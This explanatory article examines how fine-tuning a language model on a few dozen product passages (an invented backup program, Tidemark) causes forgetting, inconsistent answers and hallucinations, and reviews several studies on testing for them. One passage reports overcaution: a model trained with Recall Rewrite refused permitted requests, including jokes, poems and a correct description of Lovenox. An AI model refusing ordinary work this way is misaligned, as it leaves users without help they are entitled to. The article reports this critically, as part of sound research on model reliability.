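# Fine-tuning a language model on a small set of product documents: wrong and inconsistent answers, and how to test for them against the base model

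## Fine-tuning on a few dozen passages and the errors it can cause

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights in pre-training, where the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of text. Companies often fine-tune a model to answer questions about their product, using whatever documentation they have, which may be a few dozen passages.

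After fine-tuning, some of the model's answers about the product improve and others get worse, including answers on points the documentation never covered. The model may also answer the same question differently on different tries.

To see what the training did, a team has to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, which here always means the model as it was just before this round of training. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its tuning service, uses it for whatever model the customer starts from, even one the customer has fine-tuned before. The wider sense suits the comparison better, because a team that started from an instruction-following model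 and compared its result with the raw pre-trained one would blame its own passages for changes the vendor had made.

The discussion below uses one invented example, a backup program called Tidemark, whose maker has 40 passages of documentation. Tidemark used to keep deleted files for 60 days, and the base model learned that figure from older web pages. The period is now 30 days, and one of the 40 passages gives the new figure. The company fine-tunes a model on the passages and then asks it closed-book questions, which it must answer from its weights, with no document in the prompt.

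### Where the 60 days are

A model produces facts about Tidemark from associations in its weights, not from a table with a row for Tidemark. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the mechanism that earlier studies pieced together. Attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, first gather the tokens of a name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then work much like a lookup, with the name as the key and whatever the weights associate with it as the output. A last attention layer selects the item that the sentence needs at that point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the feed-forward layers to a switchboard wired by training. In the Tidemark case, the name retrieves a set of associations, and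 a question about deleted files leads the model to select "60 days" from them.

Zucchet and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from memorised wording. A model can reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from a memorised string, but it needs knowledge to use that fact in sentences it has never seen. To measure only knowledge, they tested the model on each invented person using sentence patterns that had never appeared for that person in training.

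How well a model has stored a fact is also a matter of degree. When Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, with some prompts and Belmopan with others. They explain that the examples before the question in the prompt shift the probabilities of possible answers, and that most systems then draw an answer partly at random from those probabilities. They therefore ask each question many times and count the fact as known to the model if the right answer ever comes up, and as unknown otherwise.

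### What one training step changes

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training tool, gives the usual one:

loss = − Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

In this invented example, the base model continues "Tidemark keeps deleted files for" with "60" at a probability of 0.80, "30" at 0.10, and all other tokens at a combined 0.10. The training text has "30" here, so the token adds −ln 0.10, or about 2.3, to the loss. It would have added nothing if the model had been certain of "30". For each weight, the training program calculates which direction would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. With this loss, the push on each token's score equals the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for "30" and 0 for every other token. The score for "30" therefore gets an upward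 push of 0.90, "60" gets a downward push of 0.80, and the other tokens share a downward push of 0.10. This makes the old answer less likely in this sentence, even though the training text never mentions 60 days, but doesn't guarantee the same in other sentences.

How far the change travels is the subject of an analysis by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. Train on a prompt x with answer y, and the log-probabilities for some other prompt x′ change by roughly

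−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the push just described, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores at x′ into changes in log-probability. K measures how similar the two prompts are in terms of the weights they depend on. Training on x has almost no effect on the model's answer to x′ when K is near zero, but changes it when K is large. A question about how long Tidemark keeps old *versions* of files probably depends on many of the same weights as the question about deleted files, so a push towards "30" on one may well push the other towards "30" as well. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this similarity stays fairly stable during training, which suggests that the base model largely determines which prompts the side effects will appear on.

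Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, and its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, and mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the damage. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data did no such harm. The attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network with no attention layers behaved the same way, so the researchers attribute the damage to new associations overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers. Their model had 44 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model, and the effect may well be milder at scale. But even a small dataset can take a few hundred steps, since training on 40 Tidemark examples one at a time for ten epochs (passes through the training data) takes 400.

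Many teams use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. This takes less compute and memory than training all the weights. Answers the model gave before fine-tuning can still change, because the added matrices affect its output.

### Question-answer pairs and plain passages

The company can train the model on Tidemark's documentation in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it writes prompts paired with the answers it wants, such as "How long does Tidemark keep deleted files?" and "30 days". In continued pre-training, it supplies the passages as they are, and the model predicts each next token, as it did in pre-training.

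When a model is fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs, the tool by default computes the loss on the answer alone, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Training therefore focuses entirely on producing "30 days" after a question. With a passage, the loss is spread over every word, most of which the model could already predict, and the figure follows a statement that no customer will type. Pairs also teach the model to give short, confident answers to questions about Tidemark.

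*Autolearn* (2026) compared training on question-answer pairs with training on raw text, using LoRA and a single collection of documents. After three epochs on question-answer pairs, the hit rate rose to 80% on a question about morning sickness, which the base model already knew something about. It rose from near zero to 54% on a question about graphene, but reached only 6% on one about "banana galaxies". Some of the model's existing answers got worse, including one about keratin. Training on raw text preserved the keratin answer better, at 90%, but taught the model less new material. *Autolearn* calls its raw-text training SFT, so that label alone doesn't show which form of training a study used. With so few questions, the individual percentages mean little, but a trade-off between learning new answers and keeping old ones is plausible given the mechanics above.

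*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that simple continued pre-training on the raw text of a small collection was ineffective, and used a model to rewrite the collection into a much larger synthetic one before training.

### Public and private products

A model may have learned a retention period for Tidemark before fine-tuning, because Tidemark is public and reviews, forum threads and old help pages about it were probably in the pre-training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that finding web pages that answered factual test questions and adding them to the training data raised the scores. The model may therefore have learned what is on the web about a product, including information that is out of date.

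The base model has learned no facts about a program that a company uses only internally, so fine-tuning has no old values to replace and no partial knowledge to build on. The model can still answer questions about the program, however. Zucchet and colleagues' models gave overconfident, wrong details about people who had never appeared in training, though with less confidence than for people who had. A model asked about an unfamiliar backup program is likely to describe what backup programs usually do.

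### Five outcomes

After fine-tuning, Tidemark's makers may see any of the following, and quite possibly all of them in one model.

| Outcome | Question | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact learned | How long does Tidemark keep deleted files? (several wordings) | 60 days | 30 days, however the question runs |
| Trained wording only | I deleted a folder six weeks ago. Can I get it back? | Yes, within 60 days | Still yes, although the trained question gets "30 days" |
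| Old and new values alternate | The trained question, ten times over | 60 days | 30 on some tries, 60 on others |
| Correct answer lost | Can Tidemark resume an interrupted upload? (It can, but no passage mentions it.) | Yes | No, the upload starts again |
| Feature invented | How do I back up to tape? (Tidemark cannot.) | Tidemark has no tape support | Directions to a tape menu that does not exist |

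Testing a model only on the trained question doesn't show whether it learned the fact or is repeating a phrase. The test also needs reworded questions and a measure of paraphrase consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer to different wordings of one question. Zucchet and colleagues, citing earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, note that a model needs enough variation in the text to acquire knowledge instead of memorising. A set of 40 passages may state each fact only once. The layout of the prompt can also matter. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* warns that if the training prompts included a context field and the live prompts omit it, the model will not recognise the pattern, even for a question that was in the training set.

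Alternation is a knowledge conflict in which the model has learned two incompatible answers to one question and may give either. If training has raised the probability of "30" to 55% and lowered that of "60" to 40%, a tester who asks once will record a success or a failure largely by chance.

The lost answer about uploads is an example of factual forgetting. The fine-tuning data doesn't cover uploads, so a test that covers only the documentation will miss the error. Finding it requires held-out questions about facts that are not in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on facts that are new to the model makes such errors more common.

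The tape menu is a hallucination, a false statement given as fact. Some studies count only questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and both the upload answer and the tape menu meet that narrower definition. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers an explanation. When a training question lies outside what the model knows, the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions get, and it then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. If every Tidemark example confidently describes a feature, a question about tape will get a confident description too. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that training answers containing information missing from the example's own prompt may teach the model to make things up. A closed-book pair about a fact the model lacks fits that description fairly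 well.

### What hosted services offer in late 2026

Several companies fine-tune models for customers, who upload examples and get back a private model. The number of examples these companies recommend varies by a factor of a thousand.

OpenAI accepts as few as 10 training examples, suggests starting with 50, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. This advice has hardly changed since Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024) quoted an earlier version in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, inactive ones lost it on 2 July, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

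Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Microsoft describes a suitable set as hundreds to a few thousand pairs. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the guide for Amazon's Nova models, recommends planning for thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task.

These numbers mostly concern behaviour, such as a format, a tone or a way of sorting documents. The 40 Tidemark passages each cover something different, so the model gets one example of each thing, not fifty examples of the same behaviour. AWS tells customers not to use SFT when the gap is in knowledge, because "it will not make the model learn new facts". That is too strong, given the graphene result, and the same guide lists answering questions from a company's knowledge base as a good use. For missing knowledge, AWS suggests continued pre-training or retrieval, which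 finds relevant passages when a question arrives and puts them in the prompt. Its guidance for raw text starts at a billion tokens, while Tidemark's documentation might come to ten thousand. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* similarly compares fine-tuning to attending classes before an exam and retrieval to bringing the textbook, and recommends retrieval for facts that are missing, outdated or proprietary.

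Fine-tuning on more examples does not guarantee better answers. Barnett and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 200, 500 and 1,000 question-answer pairs and tested them with retrieved passages in the prompt. The fine-tuned versions almost always did worse than their base models. In the worst case, fine-tuning on 200 pairs lowered accuracy from 4.38 to 3.14 on a five-point scale, as graded by another language model.

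OpenAI also advises customers to build the test before they train and to set aside part of the dataset for it. This works well for testing behaviour, but testing facts takes more care. If Tidemark's makers set aside ten of their 40 passages, the model is never trained on those ten facts, so its score on them measures what it could already answer, what it lost in training and how it guesses. To find out whether the model learned the other 30, they have to ask about them in new words.

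## A 2024 experiment on training with unknown facts

By 2023 several researchers suspected that fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model trains it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues, at the Technion and Google Research, tested this in 2024. They first identified which facts were new to the model, then varied the share of new facts in the training data and measured how well the model retained the facts it had already learned.

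### Sorting facts by what the model can answer

Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the base model each question 170 times. Every prompt begins with four example questions and answers of the same kind, so a question about one person's occupation follows four examples about other people's occupations. The researchers draw ten sets of examples at random, making ten prompts per question. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, picking tokens partly at random. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

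| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
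| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares are for EntityQuestions, a public set of simple questions built from the Wikidata database. Exact matching can reject correct answers, but when the researchers read 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong. The Unknown category was also reliable, as no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts. Using fewer than ten prompts caused more facts that the model could produce to be labeled Unknown.

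A model that never gives the correct answer may still have partly stored it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but scored it above every wrong candidate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. SliCK also doesn't distinguish a model that guesses a different answer each time from one that gives the same wrong answer every time. If the base model always answers "60 days" to the question about Tidemark's deleted files, SliCK classifies the new figure of 30 days as Unknown, just as it does the name of a menu the model has never seen.

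The categories are also somewhat noisy. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the sorting twice on the same unchanged model. About 9% of the facts that were HighlyKnown the first time were MaybeKnown the second time, and none fell lower. In tests of a product model, a drop of one category after fine-tuning may therefore be chance, but a fall from always right to never right almost certainly isn't.

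### What happened as the model learned the new facts

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on 6,142 question-answer pairs covering 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, record labels and capitals. They kept the set's size and mix of subjects constant and changed only the share of Unknown examples, from none to all. Each run lasted 50 epochs, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded results at early stopping, when the model scored best on a separate set of development questions. This happened after five to ten epochs.

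No name or answer in the test questions appeared in the training set, so a fact that was Unknown before training should stay unknown. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, the difference therefore comes almost entirely from facts the base model could already answer. Overall scores are only around 40% because about half of the test questions concern WeaklyKnown or Unknown facts.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, it answered most of the known training questions correctly, but only a small part of the Unknown ones. After that point, it was mostly learning Unknown examples, and its accuracy on the test questions fell.

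A lower score with more Unknown examples could mean that the model had fewer useful examples to learn from. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each training set and trained again on what was left. At early stopping this made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had done little harm by then. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples in the data. The models trained on the filtered sets hardly declined between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone does not explain the damage.

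The researchers also trained models on one category at a time, and on a set with the natural mix of all four.

| Training examples | All test facts: early stop → 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
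| Natural mix | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model got more than four in ten of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, even though the base model had answered all of them correctly with all ten prompts. After training on the natural mix, which was about a third Unknown, accuracy on the same questions fell by only 2.5 points. Documentation for a private product is much closer to the all-Unknown set than to the natural mix.

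The MaybeKnown row is more encouraging. Training on facts the model sometimes got right made it better at *other* such facts, with little loss elsewhere. If Tidemark is well covered on the web, some of its documentation probably falls into this category, and fine-tuning may make the model's unreliable answers about those parts reliable.

### A formula for the trade-off

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the trade-off with a linear regression, using the results after every epoch from all the mixtures of known and Unknown examples:

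accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

Suppose half the examples in a training set are known and half are Unknown, and that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. These fitted examples make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, so the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or about 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, both shares are 0.5, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%, because the loss from the Unknown examples is slightly larger than the gain from the known ones.

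The real half-and-half model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions are two to three points too low in both cases, but the size of the fall is roughly right (3.4 points predicted, 4.2 observed). The formula explains 86% of the variation in the scores. It is written in shares, but it can't be applied to a set of 40 passages because every training set used to fit it had 6,142 examples.

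Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the kinds in the training set, such as where a place is. The researchers think the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the errors to new facts interfering with stored ones.

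These results all come from one model, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Later work has found the same effect in other models, and *InstructReplay* (November 2026) cites both the slow learning and the increase in hallucinations as established.

### Removing the claims a model cannot recall

The 2024 questions had answers of a few words. Training examples for assistants are usually longer and mix things the model knows with things it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the filtering idea to examples of this kind, claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

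1. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each training answer into separate claims and marks those that need factual knowledge.
2. For each of these it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. gpt-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
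5. gpt-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

They ran this on 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, for about $44. The rewriting removed a fifth of the factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. They then trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, for five epochs on either the original or the rewritten answers, and ran two tests of 500 prompts each. In WildHalu, the model writes a paragraph about a real thing or person. In Biography, it writes about the life of someone who has a Wikipedia page. Language models split the responses into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia.

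| | WildHalu, original answers | WildHalu, Recall Rewrite | Biography, original answers | Biography, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual score | 74.4 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 2 | 55 | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 | 5,061 | 2,561 |

The Biography score more than doubles, but much of the gain comes from counting each refusal as 100%. The factual score is the average percentage of supported claims per response, so with 252 refusals out of 500, the other 248 responses must average only about 52%. A fairer comparison is between the two models' responses about the 248 people they both wrote about. Among the claims the checker could settle, the share that were true rose from about 49% to 56%. On the WildHalu prompts that both models answered, it rose from about 79% to 84%. The model's written answers therefore improved, but by far less than the Biography score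 did. The total number of supported claims also fell, by half on Biography and by about a quarter on WildHalu.

Most of the refusals were justified. The model trained on the original answers described 248 of the 252 people that the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, but for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish pop singer. However, the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the other model made 21 claims, all correct. It refused requests for jokes and poems too, apparently because some refusals in its training data were responses to creative requests.

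A further experiment by Becker and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals fixed and changed only which factual claims stayed in the remaining answers. When all of these claims were known to the base model, the fine-tuned model scored 69.9 on Biography and refused 214 times. When half were unknown, it scored 38.7 and refused 13 times. When all were unknown, it scored 38.4 and refused 4 times. The same refusals in the training data had very little effect once the other answers contained unknown claims. The answers in the all-unknown set also contained fewer claims, which makes the comparison less exact, but that can hardly explain the drop from 214 refusals to 13.

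### Applying the advice to product documentation

Gekhman and colleagues suggest two main remedies, stopping training early and filtering out the Unknown examples. Both worked in their experiment because they kept the model from learning the new facts. That is acceptable if the aim is to teach a style of answering and the new facts are incidental, but Tidemark's makers are fine-tuning to teach the new facts. If they stop while most of the Unknown examples are still unlearned, customers will still get the answer that deleted files last 60 days. Filtering would remove the passage that gives the new figure.

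Recall Rewrite would remove that passage's figure too, because it tests whether the base model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is true. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of the universe's mass and energy combined, so the method deleted the correct figure. The same deletion would happen with a base model that answers "60 days" all ten times.

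Gekhman and colleagues tried a third approach, keeping the Unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". With the half-and-half set, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% and did not fall with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at early stopping, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers. Wrong answers fell much further, from 57% of the test to about 22%. This approach could be useful for questions the documentation doesn't cover, like the one about tape backup, but applying it to questions the documentation does cover would train the assistant to say it doesn't know the answers.

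Early stopping also depends on which questions are used to decide when to stop. In the 2024 experiment, these were about facts outside the training set, so the score peaked while the model's old knowledge was still largely intact. A team that tracks only its score on the documentation will probably see it rise for as long as training continues, and will pick one of the most damaged versions of the model. Tracking scores on both kinds of questions at least shows what the model gains and loses with each additional epoch.

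These experiments differ most from the Tidemark case in the size of the training set. Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues each used thousands of examples, about 150 and 90 times as many as Tidemark's 40 passages. One might hope that 40 passages are too few to do much harm.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used LoRA to teach between one and 3,000 Unknown facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions, and then retested it on about 21,000 questions. With 50 facts and ten epochs, the model learned all 50, but it never gave the right answer for 392 (about 14%) of the 2,732 facts it had always got right before. Chance produced no drops of that size in the retest by Li and colleagues. The original model had declined to answer 3,189 of the questions,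 with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information", but after training on 50 facts it declined none. Training on a single new fact reduced the refusals to 758, although the model lost only five of the facts it had always got right.

Training on ten facts made the model lose 409 facts, slightly more than training on 50 did. The model began to repeat a few answers, and named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. Such erratic results suggest that the training settings were partly responsible. The learning rate was about three times the one Li and colleagues used with LoRA, and Pletenev and colleagues did not test early stopping. Training on 50 facts with a lower learning rate or early stopping might well do less damage. Still, the results show that using a small training set is not enough to prevent the model from losing facts.

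One remedy keeps the new facts in the training data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and checked their key findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject, and taught the model about 2,000 of them in advance so they could be sure which facts it knew. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but used only new facts for one of them. Accuracy on known people fell by more than half for that attribute, and by less for the others. This happened after only three epochs, which is another reason not to rely on short training.

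As long as the training data included some familiar examples of the same kind of fact, accuracy fell slowly at first as Dang and colleagues added new facts. When they removed the familiar examples, even a few new facts did serious harm. This suggests that a Tidemark dataset is riskier if every question about a time limit has an unfamiliar answer than if the model already answers a few of them correctly.

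Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts known facts at the very end of training. After a run on entirely new facts, a final batch of known facts making up 20% of the data brought accuracy on the old facts close to that of a model trained only on known ones. Mixing the same examples in throughout the run helped less. The researchers link this to attention. Training on new facts made the model attend less to the name in the question, and the final batch restored that attention. Zucchet and colleagues, however, saw little change in attention in their much smaller model, so the mechanism is still uncertain. To apply the patch, Tidemark would follow its 40 new examples with about ten that the base model already answers reliably. The accuracy figures are for old facts, so the company would also have to check that the model still gives the answer as 30 days afterwards.

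## A 2026 experiment on why new facts damage related old ones

A company that fine-tunes a model on 40 passages can't retest everything the model knew before. Which old answers are most at risk depends on why learning new facts damages old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan, Zorik Gekhman (the first author of the 2024 experiment) and colleagues, compares three explanations. The results best support interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts that resemble it.

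### Old answers fall as new ones go in

The researchers rebuilt the 2024 experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They used SliCK to pick 8,000 facts that the model always got right and 8,000 that it never got right, then trained it on all 16,000. The facts were of four kinds: which country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work of art or literature, and the country such a work came from. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on held-out facts of the same four kinds that it had always got right before the training.

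Within an epoch or two, the model answered nearly all the known training questions and 93% of the held-out ones. Its held-out score then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on the known facts alone, its held-out score stayed stable and ended at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, ended with held-out scores of 85–86% when trained with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

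Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had only sometimes got right, from about 64% to 43%. Training on reliable facts alone also did damage, lowering accuracy on the WeaklyKnown facts, which the model can produce only occasionally, from about 16% to under 5%. When training included the unknown facts as well, accuracy on the WeaklyKnown facts hardly changed.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that a model trained on unfamiliar facts learns to answer without a basis, as Gekhman and colleagues suspected in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same argument in a 2023 lecture, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If this is the cause, unfamiliar facts on any subject should do about the same damage.

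Another explanation is limited capacity, meaning that a full model has to lose old facts to store new ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that this can happen. They trained a tiny model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. The model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on far less text had room for both, as long as a penalty protected its old predictions. Developers do train small models this heavily in practice, so limited capacity is a plausible cause. If it is the cause, the model should lose facts of all kinds, and lose more as the number of new facts grows. But a full model should lose only about as much as it takes in, which for 40 passages is very little. The model that Pletenev and colleagues trained on 50 facts lost 392 that it had reliably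 known, which is hard to explain by limited capacity.

If interference is the cause, the damage should be more selective and worst for the old facts that most resemble the new ones. All three explanations could be partly true.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate them, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording was the same for both kinds, and the answers were always real countries. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them every time.

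With a million town-like names, the held-out score fell by 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. A million identifiers should need at least as much capacity as a million town-like names, so capacity doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also made two intermediate sets, replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

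| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Town-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Town-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Town-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage rises steadily with the similarity, and the similarity is there before fine-tuning starts.

The result is less decisive against the habit explanation. Training on either kind of name teaches the model to answer questions about things it doesn't know, so a general habit should do equal harm in both cases. But the model could learn a narrower habit of guessing about anything that looks like a town. The test also counts only questions the model used to answer correctly, while Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it never could. When Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on a single new fact, it declined far fewer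 questions than before but lost only five facts it had reliably known. That looks like a habit of answering with hardly any interference. In the Tidemark example, interference better explains the lost answer about uploads, and habit better explains the invented tape menu.

*MixSD* (2026) proposes another hypothesis, that forgetting comes from training on answers to which the original model assigns low probability. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, however, the names in the questions mattered far more than the answers. When they replaced the real country names in the answers with random labels, which must have been much less probable under the original model, the loss at a million facts rose only from 38 points to 41 for town-like names and stayed at 4 for identifiers.

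### A model of the interference

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the network as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key k, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer y has a direction u, which determines how strongly a given internal state favors that answer. The memory W is a sum over all stored facts, and the score of an answer comes from looking up the subject's key in it:

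W = Σ u(answer to x) · k(x)ᵀ

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ · W · k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds a term to W. For an old subject h, this changes the score of each answer y by

η · ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ · ⟨k(j), k(h)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer directions weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The middle factor depends only on the answers. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects, which determines how much the update affects the old fact, like the similarity K in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Because the subjects overlap, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan.

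In a toy case, Italy leads Greece by 1.0 for the question about Milan. The training data contains eight invented towns in Greece, and each raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.2 times the overlap:

- At an overlap of 0.7, the total push is 8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.12. Greece overtakes Italy, and the model forgets where Milan is.
- At an overlap of 0.1, the total push is 8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.16, and Italy still leads by 0.84.

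The toy case simplifies real training. All eight towns push the same rival, whereas real training data has many different answers whose effects partly cancel. In real training, the pushes also shrink as the model learns each new fact, and the keys move. A real network stores facts across many layers instead of in one table. The overlap of 0.1 was also not measured, and even the random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities. At 0.45, the push would be 0.72, and Italy would still lead, but by a much smaller margin.

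Kaplan and colleagues' general formula allows for partial cancelling:

probability of forgetting h ≈ g( m / (η · √(S/d)) )

Here m is the lead of the stored answer, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting is more likely when the lead is small, which fits the heavier losses among facts the model only sometimes got right. Because the formula uses the square root of S, eight pushes in unrelated directions add up to about 0.2 × 0.7 × √8 = 0.40, far less than is needed to replace Italy as the answer.

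The researchers use the formula only to rank cases, and it ranks some of them incorrectly with the similarities they measured. For a million identifiers, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 town-like names, it is at most 10,000. By the formula, the identifiers should do more damage, but they lowered results by at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the town-like names. Probably much of the 0.45 is similarity that all names share, which does little harm when the new answers are varied.

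### Some lost facts are only hidden

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses an associative-memory model that splits each key into a component common to all facts and a component specific to one. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, the updates along the common component add up. The outputs for every old fact then shift towards the new answers, and the model stops producing the old answers even though it still stores them. If the new answers are spread as widely as the old ones, these updates largely cancel. Kaplan and colleagues spread their invented places roughly evenly over real countries, which would explain why the identifiers did so little harm.

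Palit and colleagues also found a slower erosion that, unlike this shared shift, destroys individual facts. In one test of how much of the loss is recoverable, they taught OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the manufacturers of real products it hadn't known about. Its recall of old facts dropped and kept declining even after it had learned every new one. The researchers then removed the largest component from the change in each weight matrix, and most of the lost facts came back. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

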